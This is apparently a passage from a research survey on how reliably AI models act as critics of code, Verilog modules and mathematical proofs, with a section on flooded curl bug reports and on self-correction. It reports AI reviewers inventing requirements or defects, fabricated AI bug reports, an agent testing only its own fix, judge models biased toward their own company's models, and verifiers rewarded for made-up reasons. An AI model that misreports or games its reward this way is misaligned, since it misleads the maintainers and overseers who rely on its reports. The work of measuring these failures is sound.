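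The models never saw these tests, so the mistake didn't affect their verdicts. But it disabled a check meant to expose bad labels. It also weakened the method for overturning rejections, because a bad correction can't fail a test that doesn't run. With the tests as released, that method wrongly cleared eight buggy MBPP programs that the newer models had rejected, but it cleared none with working tests.

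MBPP's 533 pairs covered only 91 different requirements, so each correct program appeared about six times. Eight reference programs labeled correct failed stronger tests. They appeared 46 times in total, so a critic that rightly rejected one of them could be marked down for several false alarms. Other programs were wrongly labeled buggy when their only fault was indentation, which the model was instructed to ignore.

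For the audited set, Farrag ran every distinct program against the strongest public tests and kept those whose results agreed with their labels. This left 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. But the set also included Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, which had the highest false-alarm rate, at 21.5%. The audited rate is about 14% if we average only the three Python benchmarks, as in the first two rows of the table. The audit therefore lowered the rate by more than the 4.3 points between 20.3% and 16.0%.

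Even after this, Farrag found that 79 of the 424 programs labeled "correct" failed on inputs that their requirements allowed. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. Many of the Java programs mishandled very large numbers or remainders of negative numbers.

The critics had often been right about these programs. Farrag found 39 of the 79 defective programs by examining every "correct" program that at least one model had rejected under the longest prompt. In 29 of those 39, a model had already named the defect.

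Whether a report counts as a false alarm still depends partly on how strictly one reads the requirement. In 29 of the programs, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer the language can store. If these programs count as correct, the final rate is 8.7% instead of 5.9%. A critic that points out the overflow is right about the code. Many developers would ignore the comment, though they probably shouldn't if the program controls machinery.

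The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs under either prompt. These programs were short exercises with mostly planted faults, and miss rates on the real projects in the previous section were far higher.

The replication reproduced Jin and Chen's main finding in relative terms. Asking for an explanation and a fix multiplied the false-alarm rate by about 1.45 in the original study and by 1.37 to 1.51 in the replication, depending on the scoring. The absolute increase was 18.8 percentage points in the original study, but in the replication it was only 5.4 under the original scoring and 2.2 after Farrag settled the disputed labels.

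The false-alarm rate also varied widely between models. On the audited programs, with the longest prompt, it ranged from 5.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 27.4% for GPT-6 Luna. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Haiku 5.5. These rates use the labels from before the disputes were settled, so some of the reports counted as false alarms are probably real bugs.

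False alarms do more damage if someone applies the suggested fix. Among fixes to programs that Farrag still considered correct at the end, 29% failed the tests or didn't run. The uncertainty is large because the figure comes from 121 fixes to 57 programs.

A critic that can run code may still not test its own objection. Farrag also gave the HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra with permission to execute Python. It caught every bug but rejected 18% of the correct programs. The agent used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A successful run showed that the fix worked but didn't show whether the original program was broken.

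### Hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested critics on 114 matched pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each module was between 6 and 134 lines long. In 97 pairs, the bug was a real mistake by a code-writing model, and in the other 17, engineers had inserted it. Simulation confirmed that the correct module in each pair passed its tests and the buggy one failed.

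Mahmud gave twelve models a specification and one module at a time, with no access to a simulator, and asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. Mahmud then repeated the test, asking for the reasoning before the verdict.

| Model | Missed bugs | False alarms | Missed bugs, reasoning first | False alarms, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (extended thinking) | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
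| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 12.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 28.9% |
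| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 8.8% | 19.3% |

When the verdict came first, the twelve models together rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. All except Llama missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so they differed mainly in how often they rejected correct modules. Ranking by miss rate alone would put GPT-4.1 above Claude Haiku 5.5, even though GPT-4.1 rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules and Haiku rejected only 2.

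Some false alarms came from errors about Verilog's rules. One correct module shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in 8 bits. Verilog widens the number to match its destination, so no bits are lost, but Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed, reporting 98% confidence, that the shift would discard everything beyond the fourth bit. Other models invented requirements about timing or how the circuit should reset, or rejected newer syntax that the language allows.

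The answer key contained errors here too. All twelve models rejected one module labeled correct, and they were right, because it contradicted a table in its own specification. Mahmud also removed six pairs in which the module labeled buggy had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. With those pairs included, the models appeared to miss 118 bugs instead of 59, and most models appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one code generator. That apparent weakness disappeared once the pairs were removed.

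### Planted bugs are easier to catch

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and a planted one, so the two kinds can be compared on the same designs. Twelve models judged each version, giving 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. The models missed the real bug in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 (1.8%).

A planted bug here is a single change to working code, such as a swapped operator. Mahmud suggests that a real bug is harder to see because it sits inside code that a model generated to look right. Critics tested only on planted bugs may therefore miss about three times as many bugs in use as they did in testing, at least on small designs like these. The roughly 1% miss rate in Farrag's replication may be too low for the same reason. Planting bugs doesn't distort the false-alarm rate in this way, and the rejection rate for the correct versions stayed at 21–22%.

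### Reasoning before the verdict

In 15 responses to the original prompt, a model gave its verdict and then contradicted it in the reasoning that followed. Gemma 4, for instance, called a module correct, then worked through the logic and concluded that the circuit computed the wrong function, but its official answer was still "correct".

The reasoning-first prompt moved the explanation ahead of the verdict and added an instruction to trace the circuit step by step. To find out which change mattered, Mahmud tried each separately on the three models that had gained most. Changing the order alone raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average, and making both changes raised it by about 13. Adding only the tracing instruction lowered accuracy by about 1 point, because the model still gave its verdict before doing any tracing.

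This may be why asking for explanations increased false alarms in Jin and Chen's study. Their prompts also asked for the verdict first, so the models couldn't use the explanation to improve it. Requiring a fix with every rejection may have made the models more likely to find something to fix, although the experiment doesn't establish why the rates rose.

Reasoning before answering also made some models miss more bugs. GPT-4.1's miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. GPT-4.1 mini's overall accuracy still improved because its false alarms fell by more than its misses rose, but accuracy on matched pairs weights both errors equally. If a missed bug is much worse than a false alarm, answering first could be preferable for these two models. Gemma 4's false alarms fell by more than half, and its miss rate stayed the same. Models that already reasoned at length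 before answering changed little.

Asking the same model repeatedly didn't help. Mahmud took the majority verdict from five answers by each of three models, which left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. All five answers agreed on 93–94% of the modules, so the models mostly repeated their mistakes. Farrag found somewhat more variation. Of 167 rejections of "correct" programs that a model happened to judge twice, 28 (17%) became acceptances the second time. Votes among different models did slightly better in Mahmud's test.

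A model's stated confidence doesn't always help either. Gemma 4 reported complete confidence on 224 of the 228 modules but got about a fifth of them wrong. The models that reasoned at length gave much more reliable confidence estimates.

### Rejecting everything finds bugs too

A critic can also catch bugs by rejecting nearly everything, so Mahmud checked the explanations given for all 1,309 correct rejections. Two models compared each explanation with the real defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person reviewed every explanation the models had marked as false.

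The explanation identified the real defect in 94% of cases, compared with about 80% for advanced proofs in Kong and colleagues' study and 99.5% for short programs in Farrag's. Another 50 explanations described a defect that didn't exist, and the person confirmed 48 of these. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to be useful.

The verdict alone can be misleading, because a critic can reject a buggy module without identifying the bug. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%. Stronger models could also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 both rejected a module whose reset was wrong, but both reported legal syntax as the bug and never mentioned the reset. Following their advice would have left the bug in place.

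Both judge models were biased towards explanations from their own company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by up to 9 percentage points. Mahmud used judges from different companies for this reason.

### What false alarms cost in practice

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, have received reports of both invented bugs and large numbers of real ones. In April 2019, the project began paying outside researchers for reports of security flaws. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the payments would stop on January 31, 2026, in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) states that AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

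Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, examines one such report in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function named in the report didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the quoted debugging session was invented. Even a completely false report takes time to disprove. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the assessment stage takes anywhere from hours to several days and usually involves several of the security team's seven members.

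A confirmation rate below 5% reflects the people submitting reports as much as the models. Anyone could paste a model's output into a form in the hope of a reward, and the maintainers had to check it. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that Stenberg tried making people declare their use of AI, banning those who used it, and shaming them publicly. People soon stopped admitting to it, and banned users could open new accounts.

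Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October 2026, made-up reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, all involving AI. They were typically accurate but far too long, and the models still had trouble telling an ordinary bug from a security vulnerability.

The fullest count comes from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws. In November 2026 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

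| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, which is what the scanner claimed to have found. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. The patch suggested in the worst report would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

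Even the real bugs were mostly ones no user had run into. Stenberg thinks it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Two weeks after the reports arrived, the team still had eleven of the bugs left to fix.

Better precision hasn't reduced the maintainers' workload. Curl received three or four security reports a week in 2025, but Stenberg's weekly report for October 24, 2026 describes a stretch of about ten a day. Good reports also take longer to assess than obvious nonsense. The maintainers were "strained, overloaded", Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), so from October 26 the project made all but the most serious reports public to let outsiders help. Overload can also lead to what Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call alert fatigue in *ConceptRM*. Developers who receive too many alerts, most of them false, may stop paying attention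 and overlook a critical one.

AI systems have found many real vulnerabilities, so ignoring the reports isn't safe. AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI security scanner, reports that a wave of research on curl led to 18 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) in a single release, a record for the project. Agarwal credits the same company with 12 CVEs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in January 2026.

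A critic that reports nothing can also be wrong, because it may have missed real bugs. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg posted that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had found nothing more to report in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that within days AISLE's system had found six more vulnerabilities that became CVEs. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it quotes Stenberg's public posts, including one from the next day in which he counted 29 reports from AISLE's system and none from the other two.

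Some developers now try to filter out false alarms before they reach a maintainer. Agarwal used AI agents to search security libraries, compilers and other targets for defects, then had other agents try to refute each finding. The reviewing agents discarded about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The rest led to three CVEs and several fixes that maintainers accepted. The reviewers also made mistakes, so the 79% isn't a false-alarm rate. They unanimously rejected one candidate that later became a fourth CVE. In another case, ten reviewers all agreed that OpenSSL had a serious flaw, and only a test of the software showed that it didn't.

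## Do critics find errors in mathematical reasoning and proofs?

Critics find many errors in mathematics, but they miss a large share of those in advanced proofs. In a demanding test from July 2026, eleven models accepted about 43% of flawed proofs on average and rejected about 15% of valid ones. By contrast, critics of short programs miss few bugs but reject too much correct code. On some sets of proofs, though, the strongest models reject valid work more often than they accept flawed work.

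Reliable test sets of proofs written in ordinary language are slow and expensive to build because an expert has to read each proof, whereas people can often settle a dispute about code by running the program.

### Finding the first wrong step

Early tests mostly used worked solutions to problems with known answers. For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad level. The critic had to identify the first wrong step or say that every step was correct. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the errors, and at least three of them had to agree on each solution. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed.

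The annotators also found that many solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step. The share was 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

To score critics, Zheng and colleagues take a, the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the right step, and b, the share of correct solutions that it passes. The score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. One small coding model passed 98.3% of the correct solutions in the MATH set but located the error in only 3.4% of the flawed ones. A plain average would give it about 51 out of 100, while its F1 is 6.5. (The F1 used to score the CTRL code critic combined precision and recall instead.)

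At the time, many researchers hoped to catch errors with process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The best public one averaged 42.1 across the four sets. GPT-4o, simply prompted to look for errors, averaged 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9. Some of the process reward models had learned from automatic labels that treat a step as good if a model often reaches the right final answer from there, so wrong steps that lead to right answers can be labeled good. A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels did better, averaging 56.5.

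Many of these models already tended to accept solutions. On Omni-MATH, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted 90.9% of the correct solutions and located the error in 36.6% of the flawed ones. In the other 63.4%, it either accepted the solution or named the wrong step.

### Training critics to disagree

Weak critics often repeat a solution's own reasoning and then agree with it. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to train critics not to do this. They had a large model critique each step of a solution, then write a second critique that either checked the step by another method or looked for mistakes in the first critique. They kept the solutions for which the second critiques were right about every step. In those solutions, the first critiques had accepted 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps (14%) but rejected only 738 of the 23,706 correct ones (3%).

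The researchers merged the two rounds into single long critiques and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 4,500 of them. Its average F1 over six test sets rose from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning on human-labelled steps raised it to 67.1, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o. With automatic labels instead, the score was 63.5.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *RefCritic* that training a critic by imitation alone can make it good at judging answers but of little help in improving them. On a set of competition problems, this training raised a 14-billion-parameter critic's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when another copy of the original model used the critiques to revise its answers, its accuracy was only 15.0%, compared with 14.5% using critiques from an untrained critic. The trained critic often reached the right verdict through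 faulty reasoning, and much of its advice was vague.

They next rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, and later also for critiques that led to successful corrections of wrong answers. This resembles the two-stage training in *Critique-RL*. Accuracy after revision rose to 21.2%, and the critic's average score on the ProcessBench problems rose from 49.7 before any training to 68.0. A second critic, built from a reasoning model, rose from 68.8 to 77.1. Both scored lower than o1-mini, which was only prompted.

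### Checking the critic

A critic that gives the right verdict for a made-up reason is a bigger problem for proofs, where there may be no final answer to compare. Shao and colleagues ran into it while training DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's model for writing and checking proofs. At first the reward for their critic, which they call a verifier, depended only on the score it gave:

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

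Suppose an expert scored a proof 0.5 because it leaves out a small detail. A verifier that also scores it 0.5 but cites a nonexistent sign error earns the full reward of 1, the same as one that cites the missing detail.

The remedy was the meta-verifier, a second model trained on experts' grades to check whether cited flaws exist. The reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so citing the nonexistent sign error should now earn almost nothing.

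The meta-verifier itself measured the rise in quality from 0.85 to 0.96, using proofs set aside for validation, so 0.96 doesn't measure the share of cited flaws that an expert would confirm.

Shao and colleagues then used the same idea to label new proofs without people:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the model reviews the analysis several times, and a majority must agree that the problem is real.
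3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this review, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis turns up a real problem, the proof receives a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown away.

This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. It works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. But the review can only remove false alarms, so if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct and trains the verifier to accept similar proofs.

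The best outside evidence comes from expert grading of the finished system's top-scoring proofs. The system writes proofs, criticises them and revises them until one passes 64 separate checks or it runs out of attempts. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and eleven of the twelve from the 2024 Putnam competition, with minor errors in the twelfth. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model had usually identified the real gaps itself. These results are encouraging for competition mathematics, but they cover a few dozen problems at most and are weak evidence of the verifier's error rate in a single pass.

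### 888 advanced proofs

The 888 expert-graded proofs from Kong and colleagues cover harder material. The problems come from undergraduate and doctoral exams, textbooks and a university-level contest. The critic sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution, and must list any errors it finds. A model then compares this list with the experts' notes, and its judgments agreed with those of human graders 96.7% of the time.

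One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any curve enclosing a given area. It shows that if a shortest curve exists, it has to be a circle, but never shows that one exists. The experts marked this gap as fatal. They also noted a harmless mix-up about the direction of an arrow in an earlier step. A critic that rejected the proof and mentioned only the arrow would have the right verdict but earn only half credit, because it missed the fatal error.

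The table gives results for nine of the models. In the last column, a rejection earns full credit if the critic's reasons fully match the experts' notes, and three-quarters or half credit if the match is weaker.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Credit for rejections, with reasons graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
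| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Every model accepted flawed proofs at a higher rate than it rejected valid ones, although for GPT-5.2 the two rates were only two percentage points apart. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the flawed proofs, about the same as gpt-oss-120b, which is much weaker at mathematics. When Opus did reject a flawed proof, its reasons were better than GPT-5.5's. Grading the reasons reduced Opus's credit by about 8%, compared with about 25% for GPT-5.5. Opus seems to reject a proof only when it has found a definite problem.

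Kong and colleagues count a proof as valid only if the experts found no errors, so the "flawed" proofs used to calculate these miss rates include those whose only fault is a notation slip or a small omission. A mathematician might accept some of them after a minor correction.

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs. Of these, 51 contained an unjustified leap, such as introducing a difficult claim with "clearly". Another 15 contained a miscalculation, 14 left out a necessary case or stopped too early, and 11 were based on a misreading of the problem. In 11 more, the proof only cited the wrong earlier step, which looks like a minor error. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance in requiring a routine derivation that mathematicians normally skip.

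Models that wrote better proofs tended to be stricter critics. On 31 problems from the doctoral-level set, the models' proof-writing scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their credit for rejecting flawed proofs and −0.49 with how often they accepted valid ones. GPT-5.5 wrote the best proofs on these problems, but it rejected 47% of the valid proofs by other models and missed at most 36% of the flawed ones. It was therefore more likely to reject a valid proof than to accept a flawed one. This comparison involves only 91 proofs, but it suggests that over-acceptance is not a general feature of proof checking.

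### Accepting a proof only after eight passes

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, starting from a 35-billion-parameter model that accepted far too many proofs. They tried a series of changes and measured each on 94 proofs held out of training.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
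| Rewarded for verdict and reason | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| … plus more expert-graded proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| … plus repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| … plus the eight-pass rule | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort), for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% |

Rewarding the verifier for its reason as well as its verdict improved both columns slightly. Adding more hard proofs made it much more likely to judge a proof flawed, because most of the added proofs were flawed. To balance them, the team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, had stronger models check the repairs, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples. This raised the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepted by nearly 25 points and lowered detection by about 3.

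Finally, the verifier reads each proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if it passes every time, because a subtle flaw may show up in only a few of the readings. This raised detection of flawed proofs by 8 points but lowered acceptance of valid proofs by 2 points.

Requiring all eight passes to accept a proof rejects surprisingly few additional valid proofs. A single pass accepts 81.4% of valid proofs, and all eight accept 79.4%. If the passes made their mistakes independently, all eight would accept only 0.814⁸, or about 19%. The passes must therefore give the same verdict on most proofs, which also explains why 15% of the flawed proofs survive all eight readings. This verifier probably misses those flaws nearly every time, in which case another eight readings wouldn't help much.

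The finished verifier beat GPT-5.5 on both measures, but with 94 proofs, a gain of 8 points amounts to a handful of proofs. The pipeline also uses a reference solution, which the models in the main benchmark didn't have.

### Olympiad proofs and the wording of the prompt

Critics do better on olympiad problems. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models and four smaller open ones on three sets of model-written proofs that people had graded. Balanced accuracy, the paper's main measure, is the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5 model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

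The smaller models did worse than the leading models almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their miss rate was 13.3 points higher, while their false-alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues read the mistakes and found that critics sometimes copied out the faulty step and approved it. Other times, critics invented an argument to fill a gap in the proof, then accepted the proof. All the models made both kinds of mistake.

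One of their remedies uses the second habit by telling the critic to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The researchers developed this and eleven other prompts with an AI coding agent, each telling the critic to look for errors in a different way. With at least one of the twelve prompts, gpt-oss-120b found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. The right errors came from a list written by GPT-5 Mini, and the researchers inspected 15 of its entries. However, some of the prompts had false-alarm rates as high as 37% on valid proofs. The final system therefore makes twelve calls with a milder mix of prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. On one set of proofs, this raised the smaller Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

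Even ordinary changes to the wording of a grading prompt can have a large effect. The study compared an open-ended prompt, one based on a points scheme, and one that required strict step-by-step checking. The strict prompt brought the miss rate close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by as much as 27 points. Naik and colleagues suspect that a critic checking one step at a time can overlook a later passage that resolves the apparent problem.

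Olympiad graders also award partial credit, which gives a finer view of how lenient a critic is. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, graded from 0 to 7. They were made by taking correct solutions and planting errors that should cost a known number of points. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance agreement, and larger disagreements count more. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Models given a reference solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automated grading in education. Without those aids, no model scored above 0.53.

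Three of the four models the study examined most closely graded too generously. In single attempts with the aids, Kimi-K2.5 gave about 2.2 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 too many and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. Two other prompts changed the size of these errors but not their direction.

Ospanov and colleagues got more accurate grades by having the model write an argument for each possible grade from 0 to 7. The model then repeatedly judges how fair each argument is and makes more attempts at the grades that remain plausible. Gemini's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its average overgrading fell to about a third of a point. But the method requires a marking scheme and a reference solution, which aren't available for a new theorem.

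*LeanPRM* (2026) gives results for more recent models. Each correct proof in its test set has a counterpart in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) labelled the steps with 71.7% to 80.3% accuracy, averaged over three runs. These models evidently still mislabel many steps, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they accept too many or too few.

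### Why proof critics accept and code critics reject

Some of the contrast between code and proofs comes from comparing short programs with long proofs. The very low miss rates for code come from exercises and small hardware modules. On real codebases, the best review agent in the large 2026 test missed 28% of known bugs, and GPT-5.5 missed 27% of the flawed advanced proofs. The scoring differs too much to treat these two rates as equal, but critics miss many flaws in both fields when the work is long and the flaws are subtle.

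The answer keys also exaggerate the difference. In tests of code, Farrag found that hidden bugs in programs labelled "correct" inflate the false-alarm rate. In tests of proofs, the labels can instead inflate the miss rate. Kong and colleagues count a proof with a trivial slip as flawed, and Naik and colleagues do the same with a proof that scored 6 out of 7, so a critic that sensibly overlooks the slip is recorded as missing a flaw. Scoring the critics on fatal errors alone would show how much this matters.

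Another possible cause is that the proofs in these tests were chosen for being plausible. Kong and colleagues kept proofs that had produced inconsistent verdicts, which probably made their test harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a balanced accuracy of 71.5% on their proofs and 87.7% on the olympiad ones, although the mathematics also differs. But the filter removed obviously good proofs as well as obviously bad ones, so it should raise both kinds of error and doesn't explain why misses rose more. Several models also leaned towards acceptance in the ProcessBench tests, which had no such filter.

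There is better evidence that plausible flaws are harder to catch. In Mahmud's hardware tests, critics missed about three times as many natural bugs as planted ones in the same designs, while the false-alarm rate hardly changed. Most flawed proofs in these studies contain natural errors and were written by models to be convincing, while many of the buggy programs in the code studies contain planted bugs.

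The strictness of the prompt is the explanation with the strongest experimental support, because researchers changed the prompt while keeping the model and the work being checked the same. Asking for strict checking made proof critics more likely to reject proofs, much as Jin and Chen's demand for an explanation and a fix made code critics more likely to reject code. But strictness can't explain everything, because the prompt in the test of 888 proofs already tells the critic to accept a claim only if the proof adequately justifies it, and Claude Opus 4.8 still accepted most of the flawed proofs.

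The material a critic is given can matter as much as the wording of its prompt, and can change whether it grades too generously or too harshly. Ospanov and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode off, grade a set of machine-generated flawed solutions. It gave 1.5 points too many on average when it had a reference solution and marking scheme, and 3.4 points too few without them.

Bugs may also be easier to catch than proof errors because a critic can trace an example. Given a short program, it can pick an input, follow the code and see a wrong output. A missing argument in a proof produces no wrong output, and the theorem may still be true. GPT-5.5's misses fit this explanation, since 65 of the 112 were unjustified leaps or incomplete arguments and only 20 were miscalculations or false statements. But without knowing how many errors of each type the proofs contained, we can't say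 that gaps are harder to detect. Tracing would also explain only why critics miss so few bugs in short programs, not why they reject correct programs.

A more speculative explanation is that critics add things that aren't there, with opposite effects for proofs and code. They accept bad proofs because they supply the missing arguments themselves, and they reject good programs because they invent requirements. Invented requirements accounted for 14% of the false rejections that Jin and Chen classified. Both habits are documented, but it is a guess that they have a common cause.

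Training has clearer effects. The 35-billion-parameter verifier became more likely to reject proofs when Kong and colleagues added mostly flawed proofs to its training data, and more likely to accept them when they added repaired ones. Code models trained only on buggy programs likewise became more likely to edit correct ones. Shao and colleagues argue that models rewarded only for final answers tend to approve bad proofs because that training never requires them to judge an argument. This is plausible because right answers often come with wrong steps, but the paper doesn't isolate the effect with a controlled comparison.

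Changing what happens when the critic is unsure can also change whether it errs toward accepting or rejecting proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them, so an argument needs a working formal version to pass. Experts reviewed 137 of the proofs. The system passed very few incorrect or incomplete proofs, but of the 56 that were fully correct, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

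## Why do models often fail to correct themselves?

Models often fail to correct themselves because they can't reliably tell which of their answers are wrong. A model that rechecks its answer may approve a mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In early tests on reasoning problems, rechecking usually lowered accuracy because models spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. Special training makes models much less likely to spoil correct answers. By 2026, several models without such training also improved their accuracy by rechecking, most clearly on problems whose answers are easy to check.

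Researchers speak of intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information about whether its answer is right.

### Gains on everything except maths

Much of the early optimism about self-correction comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it, for up to four rounds, using a different prompt for each step. In one example, the model wrote a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to N. Its feedback was that the loop was slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the sum directly, and its revised program used the formula.

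Across seven tasks, the revised outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the same model's single attempts. Many of the tasks were matters of taste, such as writing an engaging conversational reply, and some of these were scored by GPT-4's preference. Specific feedback helped more than generic feedback. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

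The exception was grade-school maths, where the three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, including many wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains rose to more than 5 points. So the models could fix some of the mistakes they had failed to notice.

### What happens when nobody supplies the answer

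Other early papers had reported large gains on reasoning from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of those experiments used the known answer to decide when to stop revising. The procedure kept any first answer that was correct, so revision could not lower the score.

They repeated the experiments with and without this information on three sets of questions: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The last column of the table shows accuracy after two rounds in which the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

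| Model and test | First answer | Revised only when wrong | Free to revise any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

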